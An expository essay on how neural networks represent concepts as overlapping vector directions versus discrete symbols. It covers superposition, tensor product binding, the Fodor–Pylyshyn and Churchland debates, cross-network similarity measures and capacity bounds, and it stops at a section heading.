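# Dense embeddings and discrete symbols as representations of concepts: overlap between concepts and change under retraining

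## Two ways to represent a concept, and what retraining means

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the network runs on examples, such as sentences with the next word hidden, and an algorithm adjusts each weight to reduce the network's error. The network represents a concept like "dog" or "debt" as an unlabelled pattern in the lists of numbers it computes. On the usual account, each concept has a direction in the space those numbers describe.

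The directions that represent different concepts can overlap, so measuring one concept can also pick up some of another. Retraining the network can also change the directions, which may break anything built on the old ones. To avoid these problems, some writers propose giving each concept a discrete symbol with a fixed identifier or a fixed place in a structure, as library catalogues and disease classifications do.

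### Concepts as lists of numbers

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. The vector (3, 4) has two dimensions and corresponds to an arrow on graph paper from the origin to the point 3 across and 4 up. Its length is 5, by the Pythagorean theorem. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them position by position and adds the results, so (3, 4) · (4, 3) = 12 + 12 = 24. Vectors at a right angle, such as (3, 4) and (−4, 3), are called orthogonal and have a dot product of 0.

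The dot product depends on the vectors' lengths as well as on how closely their directions match. The dot product of (3, 4) with itself is 25, but with (6, 8), which points the same way, it is 50. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length by dividing the dot product by both lengths. It ranges from 1 for vectors with the same direction, through 0 for orthogonal vectors, to −1 for opposite ones. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

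In their widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) represent each word by how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near it in Wikipedia. The cosine similarity of "information" is 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry".

Each position in those count vectors has a plain meaning, but the positions in an embedding usually do not. An embedding is the vector of learned numbers that a trained model assigns to a word, text, image or other item. Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean* reports that Meta's Llama 3 uses 4,096 numbers per word and OpenAI's GPT-3 uses 12,288. It compares the numbers to coordinates in interstellar space, which show only how close one point is to others. In word2vec, an early method that Jurafsky and Martin describe, every word starts with a random vector. The algorithm then moves it towards the vectors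 of words that occur nearby in text and away from those of randomly chosen words. Nothing in this procedure ties a given position in the vector to a given property.

Word2vec produces one vector per word, so the rodent and the computer accessory share the vector for "mouse". Later language models use context to separate the two meanings. These models work in layers, each of which turns vectors into new vectors. A hidden state is the vector at one layer while the model processes an input. "Mouse" has a different hidden state in a sentence about cheese than in a sentence about cables.

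A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, and a concept here is a feature that people can name. A feature direction is the direction along which the network encodes the feature's strength. Suppose that "written in French" has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "mentions a dog" has the direction (0.8, −0.6). If a text has the first feature at strength 5 and the second at strength 10, its hidden state is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 10 × (0.8, −0.6) = (11, −2). The dot product of that state with (0.6, 0.8) is 5, and with (0.8, −0.6) it is 10, which are exactly the original strengths.

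That works because the two directions are orthogonal, but a two-dimensional space has room for only two such directions. A network with more features than dimensions has to let some of their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this superposition when the features can still be read back. Interference is the error that one active feature adds to the reading of another.

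How well real networks fit this picture depends on the model and the concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to word embeddings in which "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, solved 75% of such analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one. Some features have a different shape, such as the days of the week, which several language models arrange in a circle.

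The choice of concept also matters. In one experiment in the survey, researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a named concept from a hidden state, on a network that had learned from records of Othello games. Probes for "black" and "white" pieces were right 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. The network had encoded the pieces by whose they were, rather than by color, which the researchers had tried first.

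### Concepts as symbols

The simplest discrete option is a local code, which gives each concept its own unit or symbol. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call it the most straightforward scheme, easy to understand because the structure of the network mirrors the structure of the knowledge. Each concept's vector has a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. In a university lecture, Krishna (2026) writes "motel" and "hotel" this way, with one dimension for every word in the vocabulary, perhaps 500,000 of them. The vectors for any two different words have no overlap and a dot product of 0, so nothing in the code connects a search for "Seattle motel" with a page about a Seattle hotel.

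Hinton and colleagues describe the same trade-off inside a network. If chimpanzees and gorillas have similar patterns, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions also raises its estimate that gorillas do. Orthogonal patterns would prevent interference, but they would also remove this generalisation. Hinton and colleagues concede that a local code, which gives each concept its own unit, can recover the generalisation, for instance by letting activity spread from one unit to the units of related concepts. They also concede that a single unit makes it convenient to attach a name to a concept.

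A codebook is a finite, numbered list of vectors, and a discrete model replaces each hidden state with one or a few vectors from that list. If the entries are 1 = (1, 0), 2 = (0, 1) and 3 = (0.8, 0.6), a hidden state of (0.9, 0.1) becomes entry 1, the nearest. Discrete entries can still overlap, as entries 1 and 3 do with a cosine similarity of 0.8. The entries are also learned in training, so another training run can produce different entries in a different order.

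An identifier, by contrast, comes from outside the model, from a published list or an authority that assigns it to a concept. In the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, E11 stands for type 2 diabetes regardless of what any model computes. Such a symbol conveys little on its own. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with an old semanticists' joke that answers "What's the meaning of life?" with the word LIFE in capitals.

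A concept's place in a structure adds information. In a hierarchy, "strawberry" sits below "fruit" and inherits whatever is true of fruit. In a set of role slots, a concept's slot shows who does what. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) shows that a plain sum of concept vectors cannot distinguish the sequence 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1. Nor can it distinguish "the actor will see the chef" from "the chef will see the actor". If "actor" is (1, 2) and "chef" is (3, 1), their sum is (4, 3) in both sentences.

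The remedy they study, the tensor product representation, also assigns each role a vector, such as (1, 0) for subject and (0, 1) for object. It multiplies each word vector by its role vector to form a small grid of numbers, then adds the grids. Here the sum has columns (1, 2) and (3, 1). Multiplying it by the subject vector returns (1, 2), the vector for "actor". Swapping the two people swaps the columns. Role slots therefore do not require symbols. When Zhang and McCoy replaced the hidden states of small networks that copy or reverse sequences with approximations of this form, the networks still gave the right output 99.97% of the time.

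A representation can therefore be discrete, free of overlap or fixed by an outside authority without having the other two properties.

| Form | Discrete | Free of overlap | Fixed from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | No | Rarely | No |
| Local code | Yes | Yes | Only if someone publishes and keeps the list |
| Codebook entry | Yes | Not necessarily | No |
| Identifier | Yes | The symbols are; their meanings may not be | Yes |
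| Role slot | The slot is; its content may be a vector | Depends on the role vectors | Depends on who defines the roles |

### Four events called retraining

"Retraining" can mean at least four things. In the mildest case, engineers train the same design on the same data but change the random seed, which fixes the run's random choices, such as the starting vectors in word2vec. They may instead keep the design and train it from the beginning on new data, such as text that includes the past year. In fine-tuning, they continue training an existing model on further examples, so the new weights start from the old ones. Finally, they may replace the model with one that has a different design, a different training set and often a different number of dimensions. If the old embeddings have 4,096 numbers and the new ones have 12,288, the dot product between them is undefined.

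Replacing a model causes problems for researchers as well as engineers, because a finding about directions in one model may not hold in its successor. Lee and colleagues contrast the study of language models with physics, where the universe is not replaced while physicists gather evidence.

### Four kinds of change

These events can also change a concept in different ways. Coordinate drift is a change in directions that a single linear map can undo. A linear map is a fixed rule that rotates, stretches or shears every vector alike. An everyday example is rotating a street map by a quarter turn, which moves (3, 4) to (−4, 3) and (4, 3) to (−3, 4). The cosine between the two vectors is still 0.96, but the cosine between the old and new versions of the first vector is 0. A program that compares old vectors with new ones would therefore find no resemblance, even though every relation between concepts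 is unchanged.

Relational drift is a change in how concepts relate to one another, which no such map can undo. For example, if three concepts have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), retraining might change only the third, to (1, −1). A linear map that keeps the first two vectors in place keeps every vector in place, so it cannot restore the third. Two vectors would not be enough to show this, because some linear map carries any two independent vectors in the plane to any other two. A test for relational drift therefore needs more concepts than the space has dimensions, or a stricter rule about which maps count. Researchers do not agree on that rule. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

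Codes and identifiers change in other ways. Reassignment gives the same item a different code or identifier after an update, as when a household gets a new telephone number. Redefinition keeps the identifier but changes what it covers, as when a museum raises the age limit for its "child ticket" from 12 to 15. Redefinition is harder to notice because comparing the old and new lists of names shows no difference.

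### The proposal for fixed symbols

In the essay *The Shape of Meaning* (June 2026), software writer James Stakelum argues at length for symbols, starting with the problem of ambiguity. If a database files facts under the bare word "bank", facts about rivers and lenders end up in one entry, and every later program has to separate them again. Stakelum proposes identifiers that include the word's sense, such as `en.bank.financial_institution.noun.core` and `en.bank.river_edge.noun.core`, with a third for the aeronautical manoeuvre. An engineer reading a log can then see which sense the system used.

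The identifiers refer to entries in a shared lexicon of 1.7 million terms drawn from the free dictionary Wiktionary. The lexicon is published in signed releases so that two organisations can check that they hold identical copies. Each fact is a verb with up to fifteen role slots, such as agent, recipient and location. A hierarchy leads from each term down to 65 basic concepts, including SOMEONE, DO and GOOD, which a long-running research programme in linguistics proposes are common to all languages.

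No training run can alter a string in a signed file, and two systems that use the same release can refer to the same entry without comparing their internal vectors. Stakelum also keeps embeddings, which the pipeline computes for the lexicon's terms. But some parts of the structure are better supported than others. The number fifteen comes from Stakelum's own trials with clauses. Language models propose the hierarchy's links and fixed constraints filter them, so a later build with other models could place a concept elsewhere. A readable name limits how a concept can be redefined but doesn't prevent redefinition. For example, whether a payment app counts as a "financial institution" can change while the identifier stays the same.

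Four claims in the case for symbols are open to testing.

- Concepts do not overlap. For the strings this is true by construction. The open matter is whether a system that works with them keeps the concepts apart in use, and how much of the generalisation from chimpanzees to gorillas it loses.
- Concepts stay put. A test compares the same concepts before and after one of the four events, and counts reassignments and redefinitions as well as drift in vectors.
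- Concepts combine cleanly. From a representation of "the actor will see the chef" it should be possible to recover who sees whom, including for pairs that the system has never met together.
- The symbols cover what people and programs need. Krishna lists missing new meanings, such as those of "drip" and "sus", among the drawbacks of hand-made word resources, along with the labour of keeping them current. A network may also rely on features for which nobody has a name.

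Evidence on whether concepts can share a space without harm, combine, and survive retraining comes from philosophical argument, mathematics, experiments on small networks, and measurements inside large models. Models built with discrete parts, deployed search systems, and the records of long-maintained vocabularies show how much stability and coverage symbols provide in practice, and with what drawbacks.

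## Philosophical arguments about structure and sameness

Philosophers argued about whether concepts in a network can combine, and whether two networks can share a concept, long before large language models existed. The first dispute, over structure, dates from 1988, when Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn criticized connectionism, a research programme that models thinking with networks of simple linked units. The second, over sameness, dates from 1992, when Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected to Paul Churchland's theory of meaning.

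### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, compare a network and a symbol machine that both infer A from "A and B". In the network, a node that stands for "A and B" excites another that stands for "A". The symbol machine writes P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape. The expression "A and B" on the tape contains "A" as a part, whereas the network's nodes have no such parts. A designer can write "A and B" beside a node, but the label does not affect how the network runs.

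They argue that this difference matters because thought and language are systematic. Any native speaker of English who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who learned English from a phrase book could easily be able to say one but not the other, because a reader can learn any entry without the others. The argument has the following steps.

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and the same holds for other such pairs.
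2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. The explanation is that both thoughts have the same parts in different positions, and that each part means the same in both.
4. The nodes of a network have only causal links to one another. They have no meaningful parts.
5. So the mind, at the level where it represents things, is not such a network.

Step 1 is a factual claim that is hard to deny for speakers of a language. For other animals, Fodor and Pylyshyn call it an empirical question, but they consider the answer about as secure as any empirical premise in the field. For example, they expect that an animal that can learn to choose the picture with the larger square can also learn to choose the one with the larger triangle. Step 3 depends on there being no rival explanation. Smolensky's reply, discussed below, challenges step 4 most.

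The argument does not support discrete symbols as such. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that it makes no difference whether a node is one unit or a pattern over many. A local code with a separate unit for every thought has no overlap, but it still fails because the unit for "John loves the girl" has nothing in common with the unit for "the girl loves John". The argument does not support a fixed vocabulary either. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that the phrase-book picture is accurate for single words, since a learner can know "cat" without knowing what "deciduous conifer" means. The argument supports the role slots in Stakelum's proposal but does not bear on the 1.7 million entries.

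Some connectionists suggested merging each concept with its role, so that "John loves Mary" becomes the set John-agent, loves, Mary-patient. Fodor and Pylyshyn object that this cannot distinguish "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" from "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", because both have the features John-agent, Bill-agent, loves, hates, Mary-patient and Sally-patient. Narrower features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would separate the two, but the network would need about as many features as the language has sentences. And if John-agent has no inner structure, it is no more closely related to John-patient than to "has a handle", so systematicity remains unexplained.

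They concede that a network can implement a symbol system, since engineers can build a general-purpose computer out of network units. *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) describes the result as a dilemma. A network without structured representations is a bundle of associations and cannot account for much of cognition, while a network with them only implements the symbol system that Fodor and Pylyshyn favour. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) answer that the dispute cannot mainly be about structure, because connectionists had already made many attempts to build structured representations.

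### Structure as a sum of products

The most exact of these attempts is the tensor product representation, which Zhang and McCoy later fitted to small networks. Smolensky (1990) began this work in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. As in the example of the actor and the chef, the method multiplies each concept's vector (the filler) by a role vector to form a grid that binds the two, then adds the grids to represent the whole.

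In "John loves Mary", the roles "lover" and "beloved" can encode the verb. Smolensky notes that such roles can be products of a vector for the verb and a vector for "agent" or "patient", so they are not the unstructured labels that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised. For example, the vectors could be (5, 10) for John, (10, 15) for Mary, (0.6, 0.8) for lover and (0.8, −0.6) for beloved.

| Grid | Top row | Bottom row |
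|---|---|---|
| John × lover | 3, 4 | 6, 8 |
| Mary × beloved | 8, −6 | 12, −9 |
| Sum: "John loves Mary" | 11, −2 | 18, −1 |

Every number in the sum mixes John with Mary. Taking the dot product of each row with the lover vector recovers the lover. The top row gives 11 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.8 = 5 and the bottom row gives 18 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 10, so the result is (5, 10), the vector for John. Doing the same with the beloved vector gives (10, 15), the vector for Mary. "Mary loves John" uses the same four vectors but produces a different grid, with rows (10, 5) and (17, 6).

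The recovery is exact even though the vectors for the fillers, John and Mary, are nearly parallel (cosine 0.99), because only the roles have to be distinct.

Now suppose that the beloved vector is (1, 0), which has a cosine of 0.6 with the lover vector. The sum becomes (13, 4) and (21, 8), and the dot products with the lover vector give (11, 19), which is John plus 0.6 times Mary. Smolensky proves that, in general, when the role vectors have equal length, each wrong filler is added to the result with a weight equal to the cosine between its role and the correct one. Here (11, 19) is closer to Mary than to John, so a program that picked the nearest known name would return Mary as both lover and beloved.

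Retrieving with the vector (0, 1.25) instead of the lover vector avoids this error. Its dot product is 1 with the lover vector and 0 with the new beloved vector, so it returns (5, 10), which is exactly John. Smolensky proves that such unbinding vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Two dimensions allow only two linearly independent roles, so adding a third, such as the place where the loving happens, would make exact recovery impossible in general. Exact recovery from Stakelum's fifteen slots would need at least fifteen dimensions.

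Some confusions come from the choice of roles and would arise with any vectors. If the roles are "first letter" and "second letter", the sum representing "ab" and "cd" together is identical to the sum for "ad" and "cb". This is the same problem as in the example of John, Mary, Bill and Sally. Smolensky solves it by defining a letter's role by its neighbour, so that the a in "ab" has the role "stands before b". That scheme still fails to distinguish some cases in which the same letter recurs in the same surroundings.

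Ordinary symbol arrays are a special case of tensor products. NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce English, received seven letters at a time through seven banks of units, each with one unit for every possible letter. This input is a tensor product in which the fillers (letters) and the roles (positions) both have local codes. Smolensky adds that if every unit's activity is a weighted sum of its neighbours' activity, networks with local and fully distributed codes behave the same way, except in how they learn and how they respond to damage. The equivalence fails when units respond non-linearly, as they do in modern networks.

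A network that can build the grid for "John loves Mary" from these vectors can also build the grid for "Mary loves John", so step 4 of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is false as a claim about all networks. But their definition of a symbol system requires a complex symbol to physically contain its parts, and those parts to cause the system's behaviour. No number in the grid belongs to John alone, and John's vector appears only after a multiplication, so on a strict reading the grid has no parts. Smolensky would accept this, since he aimed to avoid a plain implementation of symbols, which would be as brittle as the original.

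Fodor and Pylyshyn could also reply that the tensor product allows a network to be systematic but does not guarantee that it will be. That is true, but using symbols does not guarantee it either, since a programmer could write a symbol system that accepts "John loves the girl" and rejects "the girl loves John".

### Fixed-size versions

Tensor products grow quickly. If fillers and roles have 1,000 numbers each, binding one filler to one role produces a million numbers. Binding that result to a further role, as in "Ann thinks that John loves Mary", produces a billion. Vector symbolic architectures are a family of methods that avoid this growth by keeping every structure the same size as its parts.

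In the 1990s Tony Plate developed one of them, holographic reduced representations, which adds the entries of the grid along its diagonals, wrapping round at the edges. The grid for John × lover has the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8), so it shrinks to (3 + 8, 4 + 6) = (11, 10). The compression loses information, but with long vectors of random numbers, a reverse operation returns the filler plus noise. The program then finds the nearest match in a stored list of known vectors.

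Pentti Kanerva's version uses strings of thousands of bits. Binding compares two strings and writes 1 where they differ and 0 elsewhere, so binding the filler 0110 to the role 1010 gives 1100. Binding 1100 to 1010 recovers 0110. To store several bindings together, the program takes a majority vote at each position. Every element of the result is discrete, but all the bindings share the same bits, so reading one picks up noise from the others.

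These constructions count against treating symbols and superposition as opposites. In the example where the roles have a cosine of 0.6, the two bindings overlap, but the right unbinding vectors still recover who loves whom. Kanerva's codes are both discrete and overlapping. A written symbol can also be copied or set beside others without introducing error, and an outside authority can hold it fixed. Tensor products don't guarantee this. If a second training run produces different role vectors, the old unbinding vectors will return the wrong mixture, and someone has to work out which vector in the new network stands for John.

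### Whether two networks can share a concept

Churchland proposed that a concept's meaning is its position in a network's space of activity, so that concepts are similar when they lie close together. Fodor and Lepore replied that comparing positions only makes sense within a single space. To say that two people's concepts of a dog have the same position, one must first establish that their spaces have the same dimensions with the same meanings, but sameness of meaning is what the proposal was supposed to explain.

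Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, restate the problem for two networks with different numbers of units and different weights. They accept that, on Churchland's view, a representation gets its meaning from its relations to all the others, but they argue that these relations can be compared across networks. They give both networks the same inputs, measure the distance between every pair of hidden states within each network, and correlate the two lists of distances, so the networks' dimensions don't need to match.

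Suppose one network has two hidden units and places red, green and blue at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4). The distances between them are 3, 4 and 5. Another network has three hidden units and places them at (1, 1, 1), (7, 1, 1) and (1, 9, 1), with distances of 6, 8 and 10. The correlation between the two sets of distances is 1, although the dot product between the two networks' vectors is undefined because they have different numbers of dimensions. Rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly enlarging either space doesn't change the correlation. Stretching a single axis does, so the method can show a difference when the coordinates have only drifted in a way that a linear map could undo.

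Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each network received the samples in one of four encodings, which Laakso and Cottrell compare to the sense organs of different species. Three encodings represented the measured light spectrum as decimals, binary digits, or bumps of activity over a row of units. The fourth gave only the sample's position in a list sorted by colour. For each encoding, they trained five networks with three hidden units and different random starting weights. A second experiment used only the decimal and list-position encodings and varied the number of hidden units.

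| Networks compared | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|
| Same input form, different starting weights | Above 0.87 |
| Decimals, binary digits and bumps, compared with one another | Above 0.8 |
| Same input form, 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.934 on average |
| Decimals against list positions, second experiment | About 0.3 |

The results for different starting weights and sizes are good evidence that the measure works and that these networks developed similar arrangements of hidden states. In the second experiment, the distances between hidden states correlated only weakly with the distances between inputs (0.23 for decimals and 0.33 for list positions), so the networks were not simply copying their inputs.

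The claim about different species is weaker. The decimal and bump inputs were almost perfectly correlated before any training, and the binary inputs correlated with both at about 0.6. Only the list-position inputs were very different from the rest. Networks that used them agreed somewhat less with the other networks in the first experiment, and hardly agreed with them in the second. Laakso and Cottrell think shorter training most likely explains the drop.

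All the networks also learned the same five labels. Any network that groups samples by colour will show small distances within each colour and large ones between colours, which alone raises the correlation. The correlation also summarises 196,251 distances in one number, so it can stay high even when a few samples move a long way.

The method also depends on another kind of label, because the experimenter must know which hidden states in the two networks belong to the same sample. Without that knowledge, distances may not be enough to identify which item is which. If a network places "cold", "cool", "warm" and "hot" at equal intervals along a line, reversing their order leaves the pattern of distances unchanged. The comparison therefore requires a shared list of items, though not shared dimensions, and giving each item a fixed identifier is one way to supply that list.

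Neuroscientists use a similar method. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, address the same difficulty in their field, where nobody knows which unit of a model corresponds to which channel of a brain recording. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that such comparisons can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about mechanism. For example, if heavier fruit always costs more, a network that arranges fruit by weight and another that arranges it by price can have identical distances between fruits. Adding a heavy but cheap melon would make the distances differ. Researchers now apply related methods to separately trained language models, where the same caution holds.

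### Similar or the same

Churchland claimed in the title of a 1998 paper to have answered the challenge. Fodor and Lepore (1999) reply in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that even a good measure of similarity would be of little use, because a theory of meaning needs sameness. Being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is not true of a comatose Nixon. Similarity is also not transitive. Cats are similar to leopards because both are felines, and leopards are similar to explosions because both are dangerous, but cats are not similar to explosions. Small differences also often matter for reasoning and action. For example, a landscape with a tiger in it may look very like one without a tiger.

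Fodor and Lepore's objection is right for some uses. A hospital's billing program has to determine whether a diagnosis is type 2 diabetes, and it cannot do that from a correlation of 0.93 between two models. It can get a yes or no by checking for an identifier such as E11. But a match shows only that the symbol is the same, since two clinics can both write E11 while applying different blood-sugar thresholds. Fodor and Lepore grant at the outset that nobody has a satisfactory account of when two meanings are identical, so their objection does not settle the meaning of symbols any more than the meaning of vectors.

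Their complaint also applies much more strongly to comparisons between networks than to comparisons within one. In the tensor product, John's vector is exactly the same in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", so it contributes the same thing to both. Similarity has to replace identity only when that vector is compared with its counterpart in another network.

Real networks may not reuse the same vector for a word in every context. Fodor and Pylyshyn quote an earlier paper in which Smolensky expects "coffee" to have a different representation in "can with coffee" than in "man with coffee". They take this as a denial that meanings combine in a regular way. Current language models are closer to Smolensky's example, since their hidden states for a word vary with the sentence.

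### Language models as a mixture

In *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, Boleda (2025) argues that language models belong to both traditions. The mathematical reason is that networks contain functions such as the sigmoid, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Near zero its output is graded, so inputs of 0 and 1 give 0.50 and 0.73. Further out it behaves almost like a switch, and inputs of 6 and 7 both give more than 0.99. Training determines which part of the curve a network uses.

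Boleda's evidence that models use the switch-like part comes mostly from grammar. In a translation system that predates today's designs, changing one neuron's activity turned the French for "supported" from past to present tense. In GPT-2, a small early language model, researchers traced how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some components detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name. This resembles a short program with interchangeable names, as Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted, although it is carried out with vectors. The components' roles are far from fully separate. When the researchers disabled the copying components, back-up components partly took over. Another study found that about 90% of GPT-2's attention heads, which move information between words, respond to several unrelated things.

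Boleda calls behaviour near-discrete when a small part of the network causally handles a single piece of linguistic information in an interpretable way, and admits that this definition is fuzzy. It also treats separateness and discreteness as one property, though a representation can have either without the other. A neuron that encodes only tense would qualify even if its value were finely graded. Kanerva's bit strings are discrete but would not qualify, because they spread each binding over every position. "Separated" would therefore describe much of this evidence better than "discrete". No outside authority fixes which neuron encodes tense, so it could be a different neuron after the next training run.

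The argument is more useful for identifying where symbols suit language. Boleda considers discrete symbols highly problematic for word meaning, where no firm rule separates "fast" from "swift", but well suited to reference. At least two people are called Elizabeth Blackburn, a Nobel laureate and a judge in Florida, and there are no intermediate cases between them. That favours fixed identifiers for people, places and products over fixed identifiers for the senses of ordinary words, although the senses of "bank" in Stakelum's example are more distinct than most.

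Philosophical arguments are of limited use here because most of them concern what a network could do. Smolensky chose the role vectors by hand and wrote in 1990 that learning rules were not yet powerful enough for a network to find such representations of language by itself. A trained model comes with no list of its roles, and its role vectors, if it has any, may overlap slightly or a great deal. Nor can we tell from Fodor and Lepore's objection how far a concept moves when engineers retrain a model of realistic size, or whether it moves enough to change an answer. These questions of degree require calculation and measurement.

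## How many concepts fit, and at what cost

In a network with more concepts than dimensions, some concept directions have to overlap. The harm this does depends mainly on how many concepts are active at once and how the network reads them back.

### Overlap with recovery

Shi and colleagues define a set of features as being in superposition if it meets two conditions. First, each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other's, meaning their dot product is not 0. Second, a single decoder, a rule that turns a hidden state back into feature strengths, recovers every feature to a stated accuracy. They measure accuracy as the share of a feature's variance that the decoder explains, so perfect recovery scores 100% and always returning the feature's average scores 0%. The same directions can meet the second condition with one kind of decoder but not another.

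A polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several apparently unrelated features, does not prove superposition. Suppose two neurons represent "cat" as the direction (1, 0) and "debt" as (0, 1), so that each neuron responds to one concept. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both concepts, but the concepts do not overlap because the dot product of their directions is still 0. Projecting the activations onto the new directions recovers the strength of each concept exactly.

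### Two concepts in one dimension, three in two

The smallest case of real superposition in the survey stores two on-off features in a single number. The first feature adds 1 to the number and the second subtracts 1. The decoder reads the first feature by passing the number through a ReLU, a standard network component that replaces negative numbers with 0. It reads the second by reversing the number's sign and then applying the ReLU.

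| Active features | Stored number | Decoder returns |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| First | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Second | −1 | 0 and 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 and 0 |

The decoder is wrong only in the last row, where both features are active. If each feature is active independently on 1% of inputs, this happens on one input in 10,000, and the decoder explains about 99% of each feature's variance. A linear decoder can only multiply the stored number and add a constant. It explains 50% of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, because half of the variation in the stored number comes from the other feature. A mediocre score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a concept.

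The ReLU decoder's advantage over the linear decoder depends on how rarely features are active. It explains 89% of the variance when features are active 10% of the time, but 50%, the same as the linear decoder, when they are active a third of the time.

With three features in two dimensions, the directions can be 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each pair has a dot product of −0.5. If only the first feature is active, at strength 4, the hidden state is (4, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 4, −2 and −2. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so recovery is exact. If the first two features are active at strength 4, the decoder returns 2, 2 and 0, which are the correct features at half their original strength.

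If all three features are active at strength 4, their directions cancel and the hidden state is (0, 0), the same as when none is active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart. The example also assumes that strengths are never negative. A strength of −4 for the third feature alone would produce the same hidden state as a strength of 4 for each of the other two.

### The least possible overlap

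For larger numbers of concepts, the Welch bound limits how far apart directions can be. For 10,000 directions of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions, the sum of all squared dot products, including each direction with itself, is at least 10,000² / 1,000 = 100,000. The sum reaches this minimum when the directions spread evenly over the space. The directions' products with themselves contribute 10,000, which leaves at least 90,000 across about 100 million ordered pairs, an average of at least 0.0009 per pair. The largest squared dot product can't be below the average, so the greatest overlap between two directions is at least √0.0009 = 0.03. For N directions in d dimensions, the bound is √((N − d) / (d(N − 1))).

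Randomly chosen directions overlap not much more than this minimum. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove a bound on the overlap between directions whose entries are random signs. By this bound, every pair among 10,000 such directions in 1,000 dimensions overlaps by less than about 0.21, with 99% probability. For a million directions, the figure rises only to 0.25. The number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit therefore grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

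Small overlaps add up when many concepts are active. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) estimate that the typical interference when reading one feature is about √(k/d), where k is the number of active features and d is the number of dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, with a signal of 1, the interference is 0.1 when 10 features are active and 3.2 when 10,000 are, which is enough to obscure the signal. All the favourable results for overlapping codes assume that few features are active at once.

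### How many dimensions readout needs

The simplest way to read a feature is to take one dot product with the hidden state. The number of dimensions this needs depends on the guarantee. In *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, Vompa (2026) requires the method to succeed with high probability on a given set of k active features, with directions chosen at random and independently of that set. The number of dimensions needed then grows in proportion to k. Garg and colleagues require one choice of directions to work for every possible set of k features, and their construction needs a number of dimensions that grows with k².

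The table applies both formulas to 10,000 features with strengths between −1 and 1. It allows a 1% chance of failure and an error of up to 0.5, which is small enough to tell on from off.

| Features active at once | Dimensions that suffice for a given set | Dimensions that suffice for every set |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 580 | 4,600 |
| 10 | 1,160 | 18,400 |
| 20 | 2,320 | 73,700 |

With ten active features, the guarantee for every set already takes more dimensions than a local code, which would need 10,000. Garg and colleagues prove that any linear readout with this guarantee needs a width that grows almost as fast as k², so a better linear method would not help much. Adding a threshold and a ReLU to each reading does not change that. The example of two features in one dimension is consistent with this result, because a threshold of 0.5 on the stored number is enough to detect whether the first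 feature is on, without a ReLU. The ReLU improved the variance score in that example by removing the −1 that counted as an error.

Sparse recovery, a different kind of decoder, avoids the k² growth even when it has to work for every set. It searches for the strengths with the smallest total size that would produce the observed hidden state. In the example with three directions, where two active features came back at half strength, a search limited to non-negative strengths returns the correct values of 4, 4 and 0. Theorems from compressed sensing show that a width proportional to k log(N/k) is enough. This holds if the decoder knows all N directions and any small group of them is nearly orthogonal. Suitable random directions meet the second condition.

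The search usually takes many steps, while the next layer of a network computes one dot product per neuron. Vompa notes that transformers, the design behind current language models, can in principle do this search over several layers. This doesn't establish whether trained models do so.

Garg and colleagues also show that interference depends on how much one feature's probe, the vector used to read it, overlaps with the directions of the other features. Overlap between the feature directions does not by itself cause interference. For example, adding the same large vector to every feature direction can raise all the cosine similarities above 0.9, but the readings hardly change if the probes are nearly orthogonal to the added vector. Smolensky's unbinding vectors for overlapping roles work on the same principle. A high average similarity between a model's concept vectors is therefore poor evidence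 that the concepts interfere with each other.

### Storing concepts and computing with them

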